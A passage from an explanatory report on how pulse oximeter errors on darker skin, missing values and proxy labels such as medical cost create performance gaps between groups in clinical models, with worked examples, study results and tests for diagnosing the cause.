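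EXAKT is less informative about severe hypoxemia. The researchers defined occult hypoxemia as an oximeter reading above 92% among samples with an SaO2 below 88%, so their rates are not comparable with those in the table above. The rates tended to rise with darker skin, but the estimates were imprecise, with only 95 samples below 88%.

Two earlier studies that also collected their own paired readings reached different conclusions. One, of 394 intensive care patients, found a larger error on darker skin, while the other, of 400 hospital patients, found no effect. Both judged skin tone subjectively. They also used different devices, and the differences between oximeter models in EXAKT suggest that this alone could produce conflicting results.

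### Why a point and a half matters

Wong and colleagues point out that an oximeter that meets the FDA's accuracy limits is within two to three points of the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose the readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the clinician acts on readings of 92% or less. If a patient's true saturation is 91%, the oximeter will read above 92% whenever the random error exceeds one point, which happens 31% of the time. If the device also reads 1.5 points high, the average reading is 92.5% and the clinician fails to act 60% of the time.

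| True SaO2 | Mistake | No shift | Reads 1.5 points high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Missed | 2% | 11% |
| 90% | Missed | 16% | 40% |
| 91% | Missed | 31% | 60% |
| 94% | False alarm | 16% | 4% |

The shift matters so much because many patients are near the cut-off. It is equivalent to using a cut-off of 90.5% for people with dark skin and 92% for everyone else.

Regulators' usual measure of accuracy, the root mean square error (ARMS), barely reflects this. It combines the shift and the scatter as √(shift² + scatter²). In the example, ARMS is 2.0 points without the shift and 2.5 with it, both under the FDA's limit of 3. In EXAKT, ARMS had no clear and consistent pattern across skin tones, even though the false negative rates differed greatly.

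EXAKT suggests that raising the cut-off to 93.5% for dark-skinned patients would not fully correct the shift, because the shift was not constant. It varied with the oximeter model, the skin tone and the oxygen level, and AUROC tended to fall as skin became darker, which a constant shift could not cause. Martin and colleagues concluded that they could not offer one rule for all devices, and advised clinicians to give more weight to trends than to single readings.

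Measuring each patient's oximeter error once and assuming it stays the same is also risky. Valbuena and colleagues studied patients with two pairs of oximeter and arterial readings on the same day. When the first pair agreed closely, an estimated 2.7% of white patients and 12.9% of Black patients with a later oximeter reading of 92% had an SaO2 below 88%. The interval for Black patients runs from below zero to 29%, so these data are not enough to establish a difference between the two groups.

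Wong and colleagues found that patients with occult hypoxemia died in hospital more often than other patients (21% against 15% among Black patients, 26% against 15% among white patients). This does not show how many deaths the oximeters caused, because patients who are short of oxygen are also likely to be sicker. The errors also affect anything that relies on the readings, including sleep studies and models trained on SpO2. In sleep studies, oxygen-based scoring found roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black than in white participants, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

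### What the pairs rule out

Each pair of readings comes from one person at one moment, so both instruments measure the same blood. The patient's illness, age and treatment affect the oxygen in that blood, but subtracting SaO2 from SpO2 removes their influence unless they disturb one of the instruments. Having few dark-skinned people in the study would make the estimate of the error less precise, but it would not cause the error.

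Skin colour can't affect the reference measurement, because the laboratory machine analyses blood outside the body. An expert labelling a blurred scan, by contrast, has to work from the same blurred image as the model.

Measuring the size of the error also takes much less work than counting missed patients. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 points between people, about 63 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point shift. They can have any oxygen level, as long as the shift is about the same at every level. A study of missed cases can use only patients with low oxygen, who supplied 16% of the samples in EXAKT.

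Critics can still object that hospital records contain race instead of skin tone, which varies widely within a racial category. If an oximeter reads 1.5 points high only on dark skin, and two-thirds of the patients recorded as Black have dark skin, it will read 1 point high on average for that group. Random misclassification like this makes the effect look smaller. But race could also stand in for something else, such as the equipment at the hospitals that Black patients attend. EXAKT answers this objection best because it measured skin tone with an instrument and compared patients on the same five oximeter models, with adjustments for differences between hospitals.

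A second weakness of hospital records is that the two measurements may be taken minutes apart, and oxygen can change in that time. Valbuena and colleagues repeated their analysis with stricter limits on the time between them. After adjustment for age, sex and illness, the rate of occult hypoxemia was 4.0 percentage points higher in Black patients for pairs within ten minutes, 3.7 points higher within five minutes and 4.6 points higher within two. The difference was no smaller at two minutes than at ten, though it should have shrunk if delays had caused it. In EXAKT, the blood sample was taken immediately after the reading.

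Clinicians also decide whose blood to test. In Wong and colleagues' data, white patients had an arterial blood test in 5.6% of hospital encounters and Black patients in 2.8%. If clinicians tested Black patients only when they were sicker, the tested group would include more hypoxemic patients and therefore more occult hypoxemia, even with a device that worked equally well for everyone. Statistical adjustment reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. Parr and colleagues found that in the five studies that adjusted for such differences, Black patients still had 1.84 times the odds of occult hypoxemia. EXAKT avoids most of the problem because it compares readings at the same SaO2, so having more hypoxemic patients does not automatically raise a group's false negative rate.

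Poor circulation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Critically ill patients often have little blood flowing to their fingers, which weakens the pulsing signal, and Martin and colleagues cite evidence that this makes the skin tone error worse. They could not account for circulation in their analysis, so the false negative rates from EXAKT may be too high for people using the same devices at home. But poor circulation can't explain the whole error, because the error also appears in healthy volunteers. In a 2024 laboratory study that Martin and colleagues describe, nine of 11 fingertip oximeters performed worse on the darkest skin.

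A larger laboratory study suggests that the problem is far from universal. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports controlled desaturation tests of 34 oximeters at saturations from 70% to 100%. Eleven read higher relative to the true saturation on dark skin than on light skin. Each test group had at least 24 people, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin. If people's average errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between 6 people with dark skin and 18 others has a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. The tests could therefore have missed shifts as large as those in EXAKT in some of the other 23 devices.

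### Optics or too few volunteers?

The measurement error could itself come from a shortage of data, because manufacturers fit an oximeter's curve to measurements from volunteers. If most of the volunteers had light skin, the curve would suit light skin. A hospital using the device would then see a faulty sensor, but the cause would be too few dark-skinned volunteers in the manufacturer's data.

A simple calculation shows how much a better mix of volunteers could help. Suppose R differs between light and dark skin at the same SaO2, so that a curve fitted only to light-skinned people reads 1.5 points high on dark skin. The device can't detect skin tone, so it uses one curve for everyone. Adding dark-skinned volunteers moves the curve down in proportion to their share. The last two columns use the earlier example of a patient at 91%, a cut-off of 92% and a scatter of 2 points.

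| Share of dark-skinned volunteers | Error on light skin | Error on dark skin | Missed, light skin | Missed, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +1.5 | 31% | 60% |
| 15% | −0.2 | +1.3 | 27% | 55% |
| 50% | −0.75 | +0.75 | 19% | 45% |
| 100% | −1.5 | 0 | 11% | 31% |

Changing the mix of volunteers changes the error for each group, but the 1.5-point difference between the groups remains. Raising the share of dark-skinned volunteers reduces misses for everyone but increases false alarms, especially on light skin. The earlier classifier had the same problem because it used a single cut-off for two groups that needed different ones. To remove the difference, the manufacturer would have to give the device another measurement, such as skin tone, and fit a curve that uses it. The manufacturer would then need enough dark-skinned volunteers to fit the part of the curve for dark skin. Al-Halawani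 and colleagues suggest a step towards this, using computer models of tissue to predict how calibration should vary with skin colour.

The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Some devices in the 34-oximeter test had no detectable extra error on dark skin, so large errors are probably avoidable. Their manufacturers may have used more diverse volunteers, better sensors or better signal processing, but the test results don't show which of these made the difference. EXAKT and the hospital studies don't show this either, because they compared finished devices.

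A manufacturer could separate the causes with its existing device. It would measure R and SaO2 in many volunteers with light and dark skin, fit the curve to different mixes of the two groups, and test each version on other people. If R were the same for both groups at the same SaO2, the optics would not be causing the shift. If R differed, the manufacturer could test whether a curve that uses skin tone removes the error. Outside researchers can't easily do this because the device displays SpO2, not R.

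It makes little difference to a hospital whether an oximeter's error came from its optics or from the volunteers used to calibrate it, because the readings contain the same error either way.

### What regulators require

The tests that devices must pass would rarely have exposed the problem. Martin and colleagues point out that the international standard requires readings from only ten people and sets no requirement for skin tone. The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended at least two darkly pigmented participants, or 15% of the group if that was more, but its main criterion was overall ARMS. If the device from the earlier example read 1.5 points high on two of ten participants, its ARMS would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1 points.

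In January 2025, the FDA published new draft recommendations. They ask for at least 150 healthy participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin tone groups, and at least 3,000 pairs. Overall ARMS must still be below 3 points, but the device's average error must also differ between skin tones by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%. These limits apply both to differences between the three groups, which researchers judge by eye with a colour scale, and to differences across a 100-degree change in the measured angle. The manufacturer has to show statistically that the device meets each limit, so a good average from a few people would not be enough.

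In the 34-oximeter study, the number of devices that passed depended heavily on the test. Twenty-eight passed the 2017 international standard and 22 met the 2013 FDA limit on ARMS. Only one passed the criteria that the researchers expected the FDA to adopt, while 21 passed the expected new international criteria. For 18 devices, the result could change with the choice of participants. The result under the expected FDA criteria probably makes the devices look worse than they are, because the study's groups were much smaller than the 150 people in the FDA's draft, and more devices passed when the groups were larger.

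The draft may also be too lenient. Martin and colleagues note that a 1.5-point limit is at the upper end of the differences they measured, and those differences came with large gaps in false negative rates. A device with a true difference of 1 point could pass if the manufacturer tested enough people. In the earlier example, that device would miss a dark-skinned patient whose true oxygen saturation is 91% half the time, and a light-skinned one 31% of the time. According to Medical Brief, Lipnick and colleagues called the draft a great step forward but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences without refinement.

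Manufacturers of oximeters already on the market could also submit performance data, which the FDA intends to review within 30 days. They could then add a statement to the label that the device is accurate across skin tones. Undark (2025) reports that the agency also proposed publishing a list of these devices, which would let hospitals check their own models.

The draft is still not final, and it will not replace the 2013 guidance until it is, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts pulse oximeters on its "Under Construction" list, which is separate from its two priority lists and covers guidance that the agency plans to develop as resources permit. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development* page sets a general goal of acting on 80% of drafts within three years of the end of the comment period and on all of them within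 five, again as resources permit. For pulse oximeters, those dates are in early 2028 and early 2030, and the agency could meet the goal by withdrawing the draft or issuing a new one.

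## What does a worse measurement do to a model trained on it?

Hospitals also feed oximeter readings into other models, such as those that predict which patients will die. A model trained on readings that are worse for one group is not always less accurate for that group. Much depends on whether the measurement error is systematic or random. A systematic error, or shift, moves every reading by about the same amount in the same direction. A random error, or scatter, moves each reading up or down unpredictably.

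### Shift and scatter

Suppose a scanner's density reading averages 50 in healthy patients and 70 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and half of all patients are ill. The best rule flags readings above 60 and misclassifies 15.9% of patients.

Now suppose the scanner reads 10 points too low on everyone in group B. Ill B patients average 60, so the rule misses half of them. It wrongly flags only 2.3% of healthy B patients, so B's error rate is 26.1%. Because the shift destroys no information, a model that knows a patient's group, or can infer it from other features, can use a cut-off of 50 for B and bring the error back to 15.9%.

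If the scanner instead adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 to B's readings, their standard deviation rises to √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. The best cut-off is still 60, but the error rate is now 24.0%. Knowing the patient's group doesn't help, because nobody can tell whether the random error raised or lowered a particular reading.

The table gives the model's error rate on B after training on 10,000 patients from A and different numbers from B. A separate cut-off for B lies halfway between the average readings of its healthy and ill training patients.

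| Error in B's readings | Cut-off | 10 from B | 100 from B | 10,000 from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points low | Separate for B | 17.1% | 16.0% | 15.9% |
| 10 points low | Same for A and B | 26.1% | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| Scatter of 10 points | Separate for B | 25.1% | 24.1% | 24.0% |

With a separate cut-off for each group, the model needs a few dozen extra examples from B to overcome a shift, after which the shift no longer affects the learning curve, while scatter raises the error floor. With a shared cut-off, the shifted group's curve is flat until that group supplies a sizeable share of the data, and then A's error rises (to 18.8% in the last column). So an evaluator who sees a flat curve at 100 patients can't tell shift from scatter without giving the model the patients' group.

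Real shifts are rarely constant, as Martin and colleagues found for oximeters. A model can learn a shift that varies with something in its inputs, though it needs more examples. Variation that the inputs don't capture acts like scatter. If the scanner reads 20 points low on half of group B and correctly on the rest, and no feature distinguishes the two halves, the result is an average shift of 10 points plus an extra scatter of 10.

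A device can also respond too weakly to changes in what it measures. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) reports that, in live pigs, pigment weakened the response of red-light absorption to changes in oxygen. If a reading moves only 0.8 points for each point of true change, software can divide by 0.8 to restore the scale, but this also increases any random error by 25%.

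### Equal noise, unequal error

Random measurement error can make a model less accurate for one group than another, even when the amount of error is the same for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves this for linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. The proof assumes unlimited data, correct labels and the same true relationship in both groups.

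In their setup, a true feature z, such as a student's knowledge, determines an outcome y through a straight line with slope β. The model receives only x = z + u, such as an exam score, where u is random noise with the same variance for everyone. The fitted slope is then (1 − λ)β, where

λ = Var(u) / (Var(z) + Var(u))

The flatter line pulls every prediction towards the population average. This is sensible for the population as a whole, because a very high score is probably partly luck. But it produces consistent mistakes for a group whose own average is far from the population's.

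In Khani and Liang's example, y equals z and the noise has a variance of 1. Two-thirds of people belong to group A, where z has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The others belong to group B, where the mean is 4 and the variance is 1. The whole population has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8/3, so λ is 3/11 and the fitted slope is 8/11. The model overestimates members of A by 0.27 on average and underestimates members of B by 0.55.

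The difference between the groups' average errors is λβ times the difference between their means. The gap in mean squared error is

|λ²β²(Var_B − Var_A) + (p_A − p_B)(λβ(mean_B − mean_A))²|

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. In the example it is 0.26. The table compares that model with three alternatives.

| Model | Squared error, A | Squared error, B |
|---|---|---|
| One line, group unknown | 0.64 | 0.90 |
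| One slope, with group as an input | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Separate line for each group | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One line, using the average of four scores per person | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Adding group as an input reduces the error for both groups and removes the consistent over- and underestimates. But the model then predicts 1.8 points more for a member of B than for a member of A with the same score, which may be unacceptable in admissions. Training on more students would not improve any row, but collecting more scores per student would if the noise in each score is independent. Khani and Liang suggest repeating the measurement to estimate and remove the noise.

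They then added increasing amounts of noise, equal across groups, to three real datasets: crime rates in 1,994 American communities, the grades of 20,798 law students and the grades of 649 secondary school pupils. The gap in squared error between racial groups grew with the noise in the crime data. Among law students, it grew when the model was not given their race. The gap between the sexes did not grow in either student dataset, where men and women had similar variances and were similar in number.

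For models that were not given the group, the gap in average over- or underestimation grew in every comparison except between male and female law students, whose average features were similar. This agreement with the theorem is encouraging because the datasets don't meet its assumptions. It also means that finding a device equally precise in both groups does not rule out measurement as the cause of a gap.

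### Can software correct the oximeter?

Oximeter errors on dark skin are both higher on average and more scattered, so a hospital can't remove all the extra error by subtracting a fixed amount from some patients' readings. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) tested this kind of correction on 218,000 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 from American intensive care units. The oximeters read too high by an average of 2.60 points for Black patients and 1.58 for white patients. The errors were also more scattered for Black patients, with 8.1% of readings wrong by more than 10 points, compared with 4.9% for white patients.

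They then treated the oximeter as a detector of hypoxemia, defined as an SaO2 below 88%, and varied the cut-off.

| Patients | Cut-off | Hypoxemic patients flagged | Other patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black | 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black | 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the cut-off for Black patients by two points nearly equalised detection between Black and white patients but produced more false alarms. No pair of cut-offs equalised both detection and false alarms. For Asian patients, a one-point correction came close to equalising both, though the data included one-twentieth as many Asian patients as white patients.

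The device does not account for all of the difference in false alarms. If more of the Black patients without hypoxemia had an SaO2 just above 88%, they would trigger more false alarms even if the oximeter were as precise for them as for other patients. Patwari and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra scatter. Melanin weakens the light signal, so noise makes up more of what the sensor records. And "Black" covers a wide range of skin tones, whose readings shift by different amounts, which looks like scatter when researchers pool them. A hospital that measured skin tone could remove the scatter caused by pooling, but not the scatter caused by the weaker signal.

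A rough calculation suggests that the second explanation isn't enough. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, used averages that Parr and colleagues had pooled from earlier studies. The mean error was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. To produce all the extra scatter for Black patients, the shift would have to vary among them with a standard deviation of √(4.48² − 3.80²) = 2.4 points. In EXAKT, the average difference between typical light and dark skin was only 0.6 to 1.5 points.

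Benner and colleagues estimate the chance that a patient with an oximeter reading s has an SaO2 below 88% as

1 − Φ((s − 88 − μ)/σ)

where μ is the mean error, σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a reading of 94%, the chance is 14.0% for Black patients and 7.2% for white patients. If Black patients had the same mean error as white patients but kept their own scatter, the chance would be 10.7%. If they had the same scatter but kept their own mean error, it would be 10.1%. Either repair alone closes about half the gap. The formula assumes that the error does not depend on the oxygen level, which the EXAKT data contradict, so these figures are only approximate.

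Machine learning can use more information than a fixed correction. Karli and Unluturk (2024), in *Addressing Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry*, trained a model to predict SaO2 from SpO2, race, age, sex, height, weight and the time between the two measurements. The mean squared error fell from 30.76 to 4.72. They counted patients as needing treatment if their SaO2 was between 85% and 90%. Among these patients, the uncorrected readings missed 219 Black patients and 159 white patients, while the corrected readings missed no Black patients and 49 white patients.

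This result is too good to accept without checking. The researchers equalised the numbers of patients who did and did not need treatment, but did not explain how. Their test set contained 363 Black patients who needed treatment, which is a lot for a dataset with only a few thousand Black patients, most of whom had normal oxygen. If they balanced the data by copying rare cases before dividing them into training and test sets, the same patient could appear in both. A flexible model would then be able to identify the copies from age, height and weight and return the SaO2 it had memorised.

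Other attempts did less well. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* (2025) describes a model that uses bedside information to predict when SpO2 will exceed SaO2 by at least three points. Its AUROC was 0.73 on the database used to build it and 0.56 on another, barely better than guessing. Much of the error apparently can't be predicted from such information, and some of the predictable part may be specific to certain hospitals. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* (2022) concerns a related quantity, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood. Replacing an older formula with a neural network reduced the typical error from 95.8 to 88.7 mmHg for Black patients and from 91.8 to 84.6 mmHg for white patients, but the gap of about 4 mmHg between the groups remained.

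### One model with SpO2, one with SaO2

Oximeter error does not necessarily harm a clinical model, because such models usually have many other features. Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, using 163,396 pairs of nearly simultaneous SpO2 and SaO2 readings from 34,252 intensive-care patients. They trained two models to predict death in hospital and two measures of organ failure. The models were identical except that one received SpO2 and the other SaO2.

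Among patients whose oximeter read at least three percentage points too high, the model using oximeter readings (SpO2) identified 59% of those who died, while the model using arterial blood measurements (SaO2) identified 63%. The researchers compare this to the way a normal reading can falsely reassure a clinician.

Part of that difference follows from how they chose the patients. When the oximeter read at least three points high, the SaO2 model necessarily received a lower oxygen value than the oximeter model, so it tends to flag more people in this group, both those who die and those who survive. That raises sensitivity and lowers accuracy, as they found. The pattern reversed among patients whose oximeter read too low. AUROC barely differed between the two models, so the oximeter's errors mostly moved patients across the cut-off and removed little information about who would die.

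They found no systematic differences by race. The model with SpO2 did worse on Asian patients on several measures, but there were only 605 of them. The differences for Black patients were not statistically significant, although hidden hypoxemia (an SaO2 below 88% with an SpO2 of at least 88%) affected 3.8% of them and 2.8% of white patients. A likely reason is that the effect is diluted, since only some patients in each group have readings that are much too high. If a third of one group and a quarter of another had readings at least three points high, and each such patient's chance of detection fell by four percentage points, the groups' sensitivities would fall by 1.3 and 1.0 points, and the 0.3-point gap would be very hard to detect.

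The design may also understate the harm. Both models received a respiratory score that clinicians usually calculate from arterial blood, so the model with SpO2 may have had indirect access to a good measurement. A model used on a ward where few patients have arterial blood tests would depend more on the oximeter.

In a longer study of the same data, *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities*, Martins (2024) tried three ways of correcting SpO2 before training. One increased the error against SaO2, and the best reduced it. Before correction, logistic regressions trained on SpO2 and on SaO2 often differed significantly in how well they predicted death among patients with similar oximeter errors. The corrections removed most of these differences but introduced new ones elsewhere, and they produced no clear gain by race, even though the best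 one made SpO2 more accurate.

Martins repeated the comparison with forehead thermometers, which some studies suggest miss fevers in Black patients, and found almost no significant differences. The data included only 116 Black patients, so the comparison could have missed a substantial effect.

Oximeter error may also affect some outcomes more than others. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how much of the racial difference in ventilator use comes from differences in oxygen readings. Contrary to earlier work, the effect on how often patients were ventilated was minimal, while the effect on how long they were ventilated was larger and varied between two hospital databases. These estimates depend on assumptions about what else influences treatment, but they suggest that measurement error in an input may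 not be the cause of a poor output.

### Values that nobody recorded

A missing value is an extreme case of poor measurement. Khani and Liang treat an omitted feature as one with infinite noise. In their datasets, omitting features widened the gaps between groups, except between male and female law students. In medical records, developers usually fill in a missing value with an estimate (imputation), and the method can affect groups differently.

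The simplest way to fill in a missing value is to use the median of the recorded values. Suppose a blood test detects 80% of ill patients, and a patient without a result is given the median, which looks healthy. If the result is missing for 10% of ill patients in group A and 30% in group B, the model finds 72% of ill patients in A and 56% in B, although the test works equally well in both.

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three ways in which such differences arise. Some groups have less access to care. Some guidelines tell clinicians to order a test only for symptoms typical of another group. Clinicians may also record a result only when they expect it to be abnormal. The researchers simulated each pattern in a population where one person in 101 belonged to a minority, and compared several ways of filling in the missing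 values.

One method predicts each missing value from the patient's other features, and a variant also uses the patient's group. When access was unequal, the variant raised the minority's AUROC by about 0.1 but hardly changed the AUROC for the whole population. When guidelines fit poorly, the variant did worse for the minority. Telling the model which values were missing helped when clinicians recorded only suspicious results and hurt when access was unequal.

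They also predicted deaths within a week from the laboratory tests of 36,296 intensive-care patients, assuming that the hospital would give priority care to the 30% at highest risk. The two methods had almost the same AUROC (0.742 without group, 0.738 with it). But adding group halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap in false negative rates that disadvantaged them. It also produced the smallest gap between the sexes and the largest gaps by ethnicity and insurance. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the test set had only about 3,600 patients, and probably few of them were Black patients who died within the week.

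An evaluator can use existing data to test whether missing values contribute to the gap between groups by retraining the model with several methods of filling them in. If the gap varies more between methods than between repeated runs of one method, missing values contribute to it. If it doesn't, they may still contribute, because every method could be failing in the same way. In either case, finding out which method is closest to the truth requires collecting the missing tests for some patients.

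### Four tests for poor measurement

The table lists the expected results of four tests in the scanner example if B's error came from a shift, scatter or a harder task (one where ill and healthy B patients really do look more alike).

| Test | Shift in B | Extra scatter in B | Harder task in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the feature with a reference measurement and retrain | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap stays |
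| Add the patient's group as a feature | Gap closes | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Measure each patient twice and compare groups | No difference | B's readings vary more | No difference |
| Give A's readings the same error as B's | A's error rises to match B's | A's error rises to match B's | No known error to copy |

Replacing the feature with a better measurement is the strongest test, because it changes only the measurement. The model needs to be retrained, since one fitted to SpO2 may use SaO2 badly. If the gap then closes, that is good evidence that the old measurement caused it. If the gap stays, the old measurement may still be poor, because the model may hardly use it or other features may have the same fault. The test needs patients with both measurements, and in hospitals those are the patients clinicians chose to test, who are often sicker than the people the model will serve.

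Adding a feature requires less equipment. If adding the patient's group closes the performance gap, a shift in one group's measurements is a plausible cause, but a real difference in healthy baselines between the groups would produce the same result. So would systematic label errors in one group, because the model could use group membership to reproduce them. Adding a direct measure of the suspected cause, such as skin tone, is a more specific test. Adding an independent second measurement, such as a scan from another machine, can reduce the effect of scatter. If that narrows the gap, the original features lacked information, either because the scanner was faulty or because the task needs two kinds of scan.

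Measuring each person twice gives an estimate of the scatter without a reference standard. The estimate is the standard deviation of the differences between the two readings, divided by √2. Fifty patients per group would usually be enough to estimate the scatter to within about 20%. In earlier experiments that Benner and colleagues describe, the variance of three repeated oximeter measurements rose with skin pigment, which is direct evidence of greater scatter.

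But an oximeter that always reads three points high on someone will still pass a repeatability test. Finding such errors requires comparing readings with a reference, separately for each group. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) includes an analysis in which oximeters agreed acceptably with blood tests on average. Yet in 18.9% of observations from people with dark skin, the oximeter read 90% or more when oxygen was actually low (an SaO2 below 90%), compared with 6.6% for light skin.

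Degrading A's readings tests whether the known measurement error is large enough to explain the gap. In the scanner example, the model's error rate is 24.0% on B and 15.9% on A. If repeated scans revealed a scatter of 10 points in B, the evaluator would add random errors of that size to A's readings, retrain the model and see A's error rate rise to 24.0%. If the scatter were 5 points, A's error rate would rise to 18.6%, leaving 5.4 percentage points of the gap to explain. To test a shift, the evaluator should change A's test readings without retraining, because a model retrained on the shifted readings would move its cut-off and the error rate would not change.

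If the gap predicted from the measurement error matches the observed gap, the error could explain all of it, but so could a shortage of examples. A mismatch is more informative if the evaluator has measured the error well, because it limits how much of the gap poor measurement could explain.

All of these tests except repeated measurement depend on the labels. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict who needs oxygen, but the label records whom clinicians treated after looking at the oximeter. Replacing SpO2 with SaO2 could then make the model look worse for dark-skinned patients, because SpO2 better predicts what the clinicians did.

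## How can one tell that labels are wrong for one group?

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's answers with recorded labels, so they can miss mistakes that the training and test labels share.

The scanner example, in which the best cut-off is a density reading of 60, shows that the kind of labelling mistake matters a lot. Suppose the scanner works equally well for both groups and A's labels are correct, but clinicians misdiagnosed some people in B in both the training and test sets. Suppose also that the model has unlimited data and sets a separate cut-off for each group.

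| Mistake in B's labels | Cut-off learned for B | B's measured error | B's true error | Ill B patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 16% |
| 10% wrong at random, in both directions | 60 | 22.7% | 15.9% | 16% |
| A random 31% of ill patients recorded as healthy | 64.8 | 24.7% | 18.6% | 30% |
| All ill patients with readings below 65 recorded as healthy | 65 | 3.3% | 18.8% | 31% |

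Errors in one direction move the cut-off, while random errors in both directions only make the model look worse for B. In the last two rows, clinicians miss the same share of ill patients and the two models are almost identical, but the evaluator measures an error of 25% in one case and 3% in the other. When clinicians overlook the mild cases, the model misses about twice as many of B's ill patients but appears far more accurate for B than for A, so an evaluator looking for the group that the model fails would pick A.

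A proxy label can be free of clerical mistakes and still mislead, because it accurately records the wrong quantity.

### Cost in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at an academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The software used one year's insurance claims, without race, to predict the next year's medical costs. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically. The researchers had the software's scores, inputs and label, as well as medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

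When judged by the cost label, the software treated the two groups alike. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. More insurance records would have made the cost predictions more precise but would not have exposed any problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, less controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The cause was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and to patients' relationships with their doctors.

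Comparing average costs would have misled the evaluator, because Black patients cost more ($8,442 against $7,540). They were also sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Spending on Black patients was lower only in comparisons between equally ill people, so the evaluator needs a measure of illness that does not come from the bills.

The researchers estimated the effect on patients by simulating replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

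They then trained three new models on the same patients and features, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
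| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other two models' labels reasonably well, so overall accuracy gave little reason to prefer one to another. However, the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. An evaluator can run this test without recruiting anyone if the records contain a second reasonable label. If a group's results depend heavily on which label is used, at least one of the labels is wrong for that group, but the test does not identify which.

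The count of chronic conditions includes only those a clinician has diagnosed. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If they also had more undiagnosed conditions, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one. Blood tests depend less on a clinician's judgement, but a patient has results only if someone orders the test.

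The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores. After it and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index of cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758. Nothing else about the model changed, which is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

### Patients nobody tested

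Many clinical models take their labels from test results and count everyone without a result as healthy. Developers of sepsis models often do this because the definition of sepsis relies on laboratory tests. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, study what happens when clinicians test one group less. They define undertesting as patients at the same risk having different chances of being tested, which can happen even when testing rates are equal. For example, if group B has twice as many ill patients as group A and clinicians test 30% of each group, they are probably undertesting B.

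Undertesting does not always produce a performance gap. Chang and colleagues worked out when it produces a gap in AUROC, assuming unlimited data and a disease that the features predict perfectly.

If the groups have the same features and the same link between features and illness, the model can't treat them differently, so no gap appears and everyone shares the harm from the missed cases. This matches Jones and Glocker's finding that wrong labels did little damage where a model could not tell the groups apart.

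When one group is at higher risk but the same features imply the same risk in both groups, the AUROC gap between them depends on which group clinicians undertest. In simulations with ten features, the gap widened as clinicians required stronger signs of illness before testing the high-risk group, which supplied most of the ill patients. When they undertested the low-risk group, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when they missed nearly all of that group's cases. The model could still learn what illness looks like from the well-tested group.

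When the signs of illness differ between groups, the model's ability to rank patients depends partly on whether clinicians look for the right signs in each. If they look for the right signs in B but wait until those signs are stronger before testing, the model can still rank B's patients correctly, provided clinicians also test a few apparently low-risk patients at random. If they look in B for the signs typical of A, they miss patients at every level of risk, and the model ranks B's patients less accurately. In the simulations, the gap grew as the two groups' signs of illness diverged.

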